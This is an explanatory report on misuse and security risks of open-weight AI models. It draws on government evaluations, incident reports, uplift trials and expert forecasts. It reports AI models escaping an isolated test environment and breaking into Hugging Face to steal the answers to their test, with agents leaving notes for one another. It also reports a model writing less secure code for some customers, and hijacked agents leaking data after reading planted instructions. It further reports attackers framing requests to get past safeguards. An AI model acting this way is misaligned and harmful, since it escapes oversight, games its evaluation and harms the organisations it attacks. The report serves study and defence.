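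Filtering is also awkward for developers because they have to do it before the most expensive stage of training, and may learn only at the end that the filter missed too much. Casper and colleagues expect that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make misuse harder and more expensive. That would still be useful, because in the worked example an open-weight model adds less risk when fewer of the people who want to misuse it can get it to work.

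### Hijacked agents

A company that lets an AI agent read its email risks agent hijacking, even if the company itself has no harmful intent. CAISI explains that the attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, a website or a code file. If the agent follows them, it may send the company's data to the attacker or run malicious software.

In September 2025 CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading US models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

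The ratio can make a large practical difference. Suppose a US model follows 1% of such instructions, a DeepSeek model follows 12%, and a company's agent reads ten malicious messages a year. The chance of at least one hijacking in a year is about 10% with the US model and 72% with the DeepSeek model.

GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model, did much better. In July 2026, CAISI tested it with the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks and never managed to hijack it. CAISI then used software that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed US ones.

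Developers can evidently train open-weight models to resist hijacking better than DeepSeek's did. But these models have one lasting disadvantage, which is that an attacker who knows which one a company uses can download it and practise attacks in private, without a developer noticing thousands of failed attempts. The company can limit the damage by restricting what its agent may do, for example by requiring an employee's approval before it sends a file to a new address.

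### Compliance with harmful requests

CAISI also found that, with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. In an earlier test by researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, the original R1 failed to block any of 50 jailbreak prompts (Fortune, 2025).

GLM-5.2 refused most requests for help with cyberattacks when they stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks that involved building exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than US ones. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks.

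These differences matter to an organisation that offers a chatbot to the public, because its customers can type requests but cannot retrain the model. They matter less for estimating misuse by skilled attackers, who can remove refusals from both GLM-5.2 and R1. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

### Political slant

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for US models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

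The language of the question had an even larger effect on Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025. On average, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. The slant was minimal in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since the DeepSeek tests, so these percentages are not comparable with V3.1's.

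A user who wants help with code in English may never notice this slant, but a newspaper or school that works in Chinese probably would. Running the model locally would not remove the slant, because it is in the weights.

### Are the US evaluations fair?

The government presented the DeepSeek results in openly political terms. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is part of his department, and the administration's AI action plan instructs it to evaluate Chinese models.

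Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objects that CAISI found no evidence of malicious behaviour, such as models secretly sending data away. Hartford argues that DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak because the company had spent less on safety training, and that CAISI should have compared them with older US models. Hartford adds that gpt-oss is also easy to jailbreak.

The point about malice is correct, but a company whose agent hands over its passwords suffers the same loss whether or not anyone at DeepSeek intended it. A comparison with older US models would help show whether Chinese developers are unusually careless, but someone choosing a model today needs to compare current models. The remark about gpt-oss raises a more serious problem. The headline comparisons mix the effects of nationality and openness, since three of the four US models in the DeepSeek evaluation were closed.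 The test of political slant is also one-sided, because a benchmark of Chinese government narratives cannot detect an American slant.

The test conditions were unequal as well. In the safeguard and security tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the US models with their developers' filters in place. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without anything Z.ai might add to its own service. This is the right comparison for a firm that plans to run GLM-5.2 with no extra protection, but it may be unfair to a host that adds good filters.

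CAISI's more recent work addresses some of the suspicion, and its measurements deserve more trust than the political statements that accompany them. When it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) chose its set of benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that are not public. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to check that the model was running properly. It put the model about eight months behind the US frontier, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested about two. CAISI also reported findings that favoured Chinese developers, including that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks.

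### Faults that depend on the customer

Buyers face a harder problem when a model behaves worse for some customers than for others. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote less secure code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. The code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the prompt said the program was for a US defence contractor.

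An ordinary coding benchmark would miss this because its tasks don't include the customer's identity. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) raises the same general concern, that standard evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. The committee also wants the United States to build a competing open-weight model, which gives it a policy reason to raise this concern.

The result does not show that Alibaba planned the difference, since a model can pick up odd associations from its training data. Testing whether US models write worse code for Chinese military contractors would help show whether the problem is specific to Chinese models. A buyer can protect itself without knowing the cause, by leaving its name out of prompts and checking all generated code for flaws. It can also give the model the same task under several customers' names and compare the results. If it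 downloads the weights, it can repeat that test as often as it likes on the exact version it will use.

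## Incident reports: harm and defence with open-weight models

Incident reports are the most direct evidence of harm from open-weight models because they show what some people have done with them, while laboratory tests show what people could do. But an incident is reported only if somebody notices it, works out that AI played a part and decides to publish. This happens much more easily with closed models.

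### Who notices misuse

A closed developer can read its customers' requests, so it may catch an attacker whose victims never notice anything. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to assess. Anthropic matched these users' actions to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques and found that they were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their attacks.

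Nobody could do the same study of people who run a downloaded model on their own machines, because no company has a record of their requests. Traces on a victim's network rarely identify the model either. A company that hosts an open-weight model could look for misuse, but it may not do so or may not publish what it finds.

An invented example shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose attackers carry out 200 operations a year with closed models and 200 with downloaded ones, and that 40% of the closed-model operations and 5% of the downloaded-model operations become public. The record then contains 80 closed-model cases and 10 downloaded-model cases. If closed developers improve their safeguards and half of their attackers move to downloaded models, the total falls from 90 cases to 55. Misuse would seem to have fallen by more than a third, although the number of attacks had not changed.

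Incident counts therefore cannot show which kind of model causes more harm. Individual cases are more useful, because they sometimes show which model an attacker chose, why, and whether the attack worked.

### Sexual abuse imagery

The best-documented harm from open-weight models is the production of child sexual abuse images and videos. This harm is easier to observe than others because the images circulate, and analysts can count them without knowing which model produced them.

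The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material and works to have it removed, assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images of this abuse in the first half of 2026 (*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). That was 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026).

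But 2025 was a low year for still images. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 15,036 AI-generated images and videos for 2024 and 2025 together, 8,029 of them from 2025. That leaves about 7,000 for 2024, of which only 13 were videos. Still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025, while videos rose to 3,443. The monthly number of images in early 2026 was about 1.8 times as high even compared with 2024.

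The IWF's figures do not record which tools people used, so its evidence on tools comes from what its analysts see on offenders' forums. *Harm without limits* (IWF, 2026) calls open-source systems "the tool of choice for offenders" because they run offline, accept any request and have no moderation. Fine-tuning such a model to reproduce a particular child takes little skill and an ordinary computer, and the resulting file is small and easy to share. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 specialised models, some of which imitated known victims of abuse.

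Offenders on these forums also warn one another not to use cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, since the company might keep their requests and trace the users. Some forums ban users who try these services. This is unusually direct evidence of marginal risk, because the threat of being identified deters these people from using closed services, and open models remove that threat. It also supports the judgement Kapoor and colleagues reached in early 2024 about a related harm, non-consensual sexual images of real people.

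The jump in videos fits the same explanation. Several open video models came out in 2025, and the IWF says its analysts saw offenders start using them immediately. Its totals also depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

Forum members are probably more careful about anonymity than other offenders. The IWF also finds abuse images on chatbot sites and in apps that "undress" people in photographs, which anyone can use without setting up a model. The IWF does not say which models these services run on, so the share of the material that came from open weights is unknown. The true amount is larger than the count, because offenders keep many models and images on offline devices or exchange them through encrypted networks.

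AI-generated material is still a small proportion of what the IWF handles, but it tends to be more extreme. In 2025, 65% of the AI-generated videos fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other illegal videos. AI-generated material also harms real children, because offenders use photographs of past victims to make new images of them.

Many image models can run on a laptop, so hardware keeps hardly anyone from using them. In that respect they are a poor guide to the largest language models, but a better guide to what may happen when language models that small gain a dangerous ability.

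### Hacking with open-weight language models

In an early case of state use, the Russian group APT28 targeted Ukrainian government agencies with malware that queried a language model while running. Ukraine's computer emergency team found the malware in mid-2025. According to the security website SnailSploit, it sent its queries to Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, through a service on Hugging Face. The group therefore did not run the model itself, and a company could in principle have seen the requests.

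TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, says Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI to do routine tasks and develop malware (NDTV, *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*). One group used DeepSeek to write exploits, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek.

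It is unclear how much of the doubling AI caused, because the groups may have grown or received new orders in the same period. TeamT5 also could not always tell which model the groups had used. Its evidence that they use DeepSeek is better, because it obtained scripts and logs from several operations.

The most detailed case comes from Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A Chinese-speaking hacker connected DeepSeek to an open-source agent program and directed it through the messaging app Telegram. In a May 2026 session, the agent looked for software with known flaws, downloaded published attack code and chose its own targets. When one approach failed, it searched for a more promising flaw and started again.

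The agent found about 25,000 Chinese systems running the second program it had chosen to attack. It sampled about 100, probed roughly 40 and identified three with vulnerable versions. It failed to break into any of them, because the attack code needed a web form that anyone could use and the forms it found required a login. The hacker did better by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems.

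The autonomous part of this campaign led to no confirmed break-ins. Unit 42 still considers it a serious warning, because only the targets' settings stopped the agent and because the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. In an undated analysis, Unit 42 found gains in efficiency but no meaningful change in what attackers could do with AI. Greater efficiency can still increase harm if it lets the same people attack more targets.

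Investigators learned all this because the agent had started a file server in the hacker's home folder, which accidentally exposed the attack scripts, target lists and logs to the internet. A more careful hacker with the same tools would probably not appear in any report.

### Do attackers switch when a closed model blocks them?

Unit 42's report on the hacker comes closest to answering this. The hacker had also set up Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but apparently used Claude Code only to test the connection. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that, after repeated attempts, it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 infers that such controls probably led the hacker to choose the most permissive model available. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, similarly says that Chinese hackers in general want Western models but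 find their safeguards much harder to get around.

However, the hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own service, as any customer of a closed model would. The hacker benefited from the service's weak safeguards, and a closed model with equally weak safeguards would have been just as useful. DeepSeek could also have blocked the account. Open weights would matter after a block, because the hacker could then use the same model through another host or run it on rented machines.

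Many attackers instead find ways to keep using closed models. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into about 30 organisations. Slime22, another group that TeamT5 tracks, posed as an engineer doing a security test to get Claude to help it move through a Taiwanese technology company's network. An attacker described in Lawfare met very little resistance from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 after framing the requests in the right way.

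Other attackers replace the accounts they lose. Google Cloud describes services that register accounts automatically and sell attackers anonymous access to premium models. According to Transmit Security, a company that sells fraud protection, Google also found that some "private" criminal models on underground markets were commercial AI services under another name. Transmit Security expects criminals to use closed models for some parts of an operation and open ones for others.

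The table compares the cases by model and by how they came to light.

| Case | Model | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| APT28 malware, mid-2025 | Qwen (open-weight), hosted | Ukraine's emergency team found the malware |
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, September 2025 | Claude (closed) | Anthropic detected suspicious activity |
| Hacking-software company, by February 2026 | ChatGPT (closed) | Researchers found screenshots on a public drive |
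| Hacker with an autonomous agent, May 2026 | DeepSeek (open-weight), developer's service | The agent exposed the hacker's files |
| Ransom attack, reported in September 2026 | "Frontier" models | The attacker told negotiators |

The attacker did not run the model privately in either of the open-weight cases. This probably reflects what investigators can see more than what attackers do. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* found that individual criminals were increasingly running open-source AI tools on their own machines in the first half of 2026. The ransom case, which OODA Loop's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* summarises, is also weak evidence because a criminal negotiating a ransom has reason to exaggerate.

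Cost also slows attackers' switch to open-weight models. By August 2026 TeamT5 had no record of an attack with Kimi K3, and its researchers thought the model was too expensive for hackers to run. But some attacks don't need a model that large. The Lawfare essay argues that the attacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could now automate the same work with Qwen 3.6, which runs locally.

In the worked example, an equally capable open-weight model adds more harm when closed safeguards were stopping more people. Hackers who can talk their way past a closed model's safeguards have less to gain from an open one. Offenders on the forums the IWF reported on seem to be deterred from closed models by the fear of being traced, so open models make a larger difference to them. This comparison is rough because incident reports leave out hackers who gave up after a refusal, which makes closed safeguards look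 weaker than they are.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test, according to OpenAI (2026). Hugging Face had already reported that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole attack, but it did not know who was behind it or which model they had used. OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible.

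The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters it applies to customers' requests. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already a product. The other did most of the damage. It was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams, and had never planned to release.

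OpenAI's technical report makes it possible to reconstruct the order of events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 June–4 July | Agents take over an internal server that supplies software packages to the test environment |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes the server offline, makes repairs and restarts its cyber tests |
| 8–9 July | Agents find another flaw in the same server software and reach the internet |
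| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates an alert and traces the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

The agents got in by uploading a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal files and later run commands. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one process to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They shared passwords and methods by leaving notes for one another on OpenAI's package server. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public model or dataset.

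OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call connected it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. After the repairs in early July, the managers responsible for incident response still did not know what the agents' notes meant. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It also argues that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

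### How an open-weight model helped the defenders

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to pick out suspicious events, detected the break-in. The staff then had to find out what the agents had done and which passwords they had taken. The log held more than 17,000 events, most of them failed attempts or decoys. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as later saying that reconstructing them by hand was impractical.

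Hugging Face staff first sent the attack data to leading models through commercial services, which blocked the requests. A model has to read real attack commands and malicious code to analyse an attack, and the safeguards could not distinguish defenders who submitted such material from attackers. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company. The work took hours instead of the usual days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

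GLM-5.2 helped the company understand the damage and replace the right credentials, since stolen credentials can let an attacker back in. It did not stop the attack itself. This is a single case, reported by a company that makes its money from open models. The company did not name the services that had blocked it, so outsiders cannot repeat the attempt. Its account is still plausible, because OpenAI expects its own safeguards to hinder some defenders.

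*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, as saying, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Opponents of limits on US models soon cited the incident. But Hugging Face warned in its disclosure that the incident is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its narrower advice is that defenders should choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it.

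That advice is harder for a small company to follow. A commenter under the disclosure asked whether firms without Hugging Face's hardware could do the same, and another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers would be enough. That setup would require a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, which might make more mistakes. A firm could rent machines instead, but then its attack records, including any passwords in them, would leave its premises.

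Successful defence is probably reported even less often than misuse. A company that uses an open-weight model to deal with a break-in has little reason to publicise the break-in or its use of the model, so the single well-documented case is almost no evidence of how common such use is.

### Trusted access for defenders

OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives approved defenders models with fewer restrictions. It invited others to apply. Anthropic has a similar programme. In the worked example, such programmes would let a developer keep its safeguards against misuse while hindering defenders less.

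A defender in one of these programmes can use a stronger model than any it could download. The extra capability probably matters little for sorting through logs, which GLM-5.2 did well enough, but more for finding unknown flaws before an attacker does.

Trusted access also has drawbacks that an open-weight model avoids. The defender has to apply, preferably before an attack, and the developer can refuse or later withdraw access. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that such programmes often cover only some of a developer's models, and says it is unclear whether they would have solved Hugging Face's problem. The defender also has to send its logs to an outside company. If Hugging Face had sent its logs to OpenAI that week, it would have handed over credentials that OpenAI's agents had stolen, though neither company yet knew those agents were responsible.

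A security team that can afford both should therefore have trusted access to a closed model for the hardest work and a downloaded model for sensitive records or for when the closed model suddenly refuses a request. Giving defenders better access to closed models would weaken one argument for releasing open weights. But it would not help teams that the developer rejects or that lose access because of a government order, as users of Mythos 5 did in June.

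### Risks inside closed companies

The agents broke in over the internet to take something Hugging Face held, so the intrusion did not depend on Hugging Face being an OpenAI customer. A company that had cancelled every closed subscription and moved all its work to GLM-5.2 would have been just as exposed. Switching to open-weight models protects users from losing a closed service, but not from accidents at the companies that used to provide it.

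Safeguards for customers would not have helped either, because the model that did most of the damage was never for sale and OpenAI had switched off the relevant filters. Preventing another such accident depends on how developers isolate and monitor models during training and testing. OpenAI has since promised stronger network barriers, closer monitoring of its models' reasoning and a more centralised response to incidents. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour independently.

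Z.ai and Moonshot also train and test models before release and could make the same mistake, so open development isn't necessarily safer in this respect. Once a model with this level of hacking ability is open-weight, anyone who downloads it can give it a difficult goal and run it on a badly isolated computer. Such accidents could then start in more places, few of which would have a security team.

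An accident would also be harder to trace if the agents ran on a downloaded model. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and could not tell whether the attacker was using a closed model or an open one. It learned the answer from OpenAI, which found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had collected, contacted the company and compared records. If the agents had been running on a downloaded model on someone's spare server, there might have been no second set of records to compare.

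## Human trials and expert forecasts: biological misuse

Biology could account for most of the total risk from misuse. For example, if an attack that would kill a million people has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. A model release that raised the chance to 1.5% would add 5,000. No one is known to have caused an epidemic with an AI model's help, so researchers cannot estimate the likelihood of one from incident reports. They rely instead on trials, which measure how much AI models help people with biological work, and on experts' forecasts.

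Bengio and colleagues report that several closed developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with only the other resources they have. To measure it, researchers randomly assign volunteers to do the same task with or without the model. Random assignment spreads skill and motivation roughly evenly between the groups, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. The control group gets the internet so that the measured uplift doesn't include help that a search engine also gives. Ideally, the people who judge the results don't know who used AI.

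Such trials need many participants. Suppose 20 of 100 people succeed with a model and 10 of 100 succeed without it. The observed success rate is twice as high with the model, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1 to 4, so even a trial of 200 people can barely rule out that the model made no difference.

### Novices in a laboratory

The non-profit Active Site ran the largest published trial with real laboratory work, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks. The tasks resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Before the trial, everyone had four hours of training in using AI models. Staff also taught laboratory safety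 but no laboratory techniques.

Of the participants, 76 could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading closed models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Users of open-weight models can switch such filters off, so this makes the trial more relevant to those models.

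The main test was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was widest in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but it fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

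Too few participants finished the core tasks for the main comparison to be very informative. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all five tasks after the fact, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little. A fivefold effect looks unlikely, but the result is not evidence that the models had no effect.

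The participants' habits suggest why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo of their work to a model. The models also often made mistakes in tasks that required analysing DNA sequences, and novices would have struggled to notice them.

### Answers and plans on a computer

AI helped novices far more with biology problems on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They were 4.16 times as accurate with AI models as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Several of the models were the same as in the laboratory trial. Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

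The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. However, only ten people received the written questions, and they alternated between working with and without AI, so a few individuals had a large influence on the result.

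*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work. The warning is reasonable, since four times the accuracy on a test does not mean four times the chance of making a virus. The difference between the two sets of estimates is still consistent with the view that laboratory work is a separate obstacle.

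Planning falls between answering questions and doing the work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased Amazon model with 527 people, who wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The biology part had 139 participants. Some worked with the model, some with only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and then used it to revise the plan. Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved AI.

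The study found no material uplift in biology. It counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the measure's scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans, yet the more sceptical panel put the average chance of delivering a weapon at only 7%. These figures are opinions, because nobody carried out any of the plans.

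The model did give material uplift for radiological weapons. Amazon then retrained it and updated the system that filters its conversations, and it fell below the thresholds in a repeat test. Users of an open-weight model could undo both measures.

### Open-weight models have reached the tested level

Hong and colleagues tested only closed models, but open-weight models have since caught up with them on written tests. OpenAI's gpt-oss was already close to o3 on several biology tests while the trial was running. If open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, the best of them would have matched the other models in the trial by about spring 2026.

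More recent scores come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model. Reflection AI ran 13 open-weight models on tests that SecureBio developed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Expert reference | Beam | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical virology (text only) | 21.1 | 52.0 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) |
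| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31 | 61.0 | 61.0 (Beam) |
| General molecular biology | 33 | 48.5 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems | 14 | 37.9 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) |

All 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test. For comparison, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports virology test scores of about 52% for frontier models and about 22% for experts. These figures make a large gap between open-weight and frontier models unlikely on this kind of question, but they don't prove that open-weight models have caught up in virology, because the versions of the test differ.

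Reflection AI also ran its own small trial. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to plan how to recreate a past pandemic virus, ten of them with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 points and Kimi K3 users averaged 6.6, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

The company concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot support this, because it had no comparison group that used only the internet. The person who scored 56 might have done as well without AI, or might be one of a minority whom the model helps a great deal, which would matter because the risk of a rare catastrophe depends more on such people than on the typical user.

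The trial is slightly better evidence for the narrower claim that Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 already offers. However, in a separate test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. If Beam's refusals were active in the trial, its users may have scored lower because it refused their requests, and an attacker could remove those refusals.

### Trials take longer than releases

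Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, one of the trial's senior researchers writes in an essay for METR (2026). The essay proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether quicker tests are accurate. If a trial finds a serious problem with a closed model, its developer can tighten the safeguards, but the essay acknowledges that this plan fails for a release that nobody can roll back.

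Developers of open-weight models therefore need the evidence before they publish a model. They could get some of it from trials of closed models, which reach each level of capability first, but only if the results come quickly. Active Site's results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. By then, open-weight models were already close to the level of the models in the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, far less than training a leading model. METR's essay attributes the shortage of trials mainly to a lack of people who can run them.

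### The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates

Even a perfect trial would show only how well people do a task. Estimating the chance of an epidemic also requires judging how many people would try to cause one, whether they could get materials and whether the authorities would stop them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

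| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

For the safeguards in the last row, the summary's key findings mention measures against jailbreaking and a legal duty for DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The fuller description adds that frontier models would have to be proprietary, with closed weights, so the scenario rules out open-weight models at the frontier.

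Together, the safeguards reduce the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, that would save at least 850 lives a year on average. This is one of the few estimates for a policy that includes closed access, but the summary gives no separate figure for closed weights. If screening accounts for most of the reduction, closed access might reduce the risk only slightly. The estimate also applies to a rule covering every frontier model, and one developer that keeps its weights private while others publish theirs reduces the risk much less.

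The condition in the second row had already been met. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 matched the top virologists by April 2025, although most participants had expected this only after 2030. Taken literally, the study now implies a yearly risk of 1.5% instead of 0.3%.

A later survey casts doubt on that reading. After o3 had passed the virology test, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts how likely a similar event was in 2028. The median estimate was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the panel was different and the definition also covered outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. But it suggests that the first panel expected a high test score to change the real world more than it has.

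The second panel also forecast the result of the Active Site trial. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would finish the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Among the 65 panelists who answered again after learning the result, the median estimate of the risk of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise that estimate to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI increased the completion rate from 5% to 25%.

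### How far to trust the forecasts

Experts' forecasts about AI and biology have been poor, with errors in both directions. They expected a model to match top virologists years later than one did, and then greatly overestimated how much such models would help novices. Generalist forecasters predicted the trial's results most accurately, and virologists least accurately. AI has progressed faster than forecast, but that does not necessarily mean the risk is also higher than forecast.

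Ten years without such an epidemic would do little to show whether the yearly risk is 0.3% or 1.5%, since the chance of such a decade is 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher. The forecasters also disagreed widely. In the second panel's first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

The forecasts are still useful for comparing policies, since a forecaster who is wrong about the baseline risk may still be right that screening would reduce it. They also show which evidence would change people's minds. The panel's estimates moved much closer together after its members saw the trial result and one another's forecasts.

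### Skills and materials as the limit

Some researchers argue that information was never the main obstacle to biological misuse. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024) judged the research on AI and biological risk to be early and often speculative. Some of them worked at Cohere and Mistral, which publish open-weight models, but the laboratory trial partly supports their caution. Its participants also had an easier task than an attacker would, because Active Site supplied the equipment and materials and did not ask them to combine the steps into one project.

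The same trial weakens the argument in other ways. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which many experts had thought required a teacher, and five completed all the core tasks in eight weeks. An attacker could spend longer than that and use better models than those of mid-2025. Physical skill may also become less necessary. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, reports in *Risky Business* that automated laboratories, some of which customers use remotely, are removing the need for years of hands-on training.

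These limits constrain some attackers more than others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that lone actors mainly gain information, while an organised group can pool skills and equipment to use it. States gain relatively less because they are already so capable, but even a modest improvement could matter. The trials of novices therefore offer some reassurance about lone amateurs using today's open-weight models, but very little about trained teams. METR's essay calls for trials with experts, which will be harder to organise.

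### Screening of DNA orders

If materials are a bottleneck, it makes sense to guard them. Companies that make DNA to order can check each customer's identity and compare the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms. These checks work whether the customer got help from Claude, a private copy of Kimi K3 or a textbook. A supplier can also improve its checks for all future orders, while a model's developer has no such control over copies that people have already downloaded.

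The institute's figures can illustrate why screening matters more when open-weight substitutes exist. In its influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline of 0.3%, and the combined safeguards cut that addition to 0.1 percentage points. This illustration assumes that closed access and screening each reduce the addition by the same proportion, about two-thirds.

| | No mandatory screening | Mandatory screening |
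|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models at the frontier | 1.25% | 0.61% |
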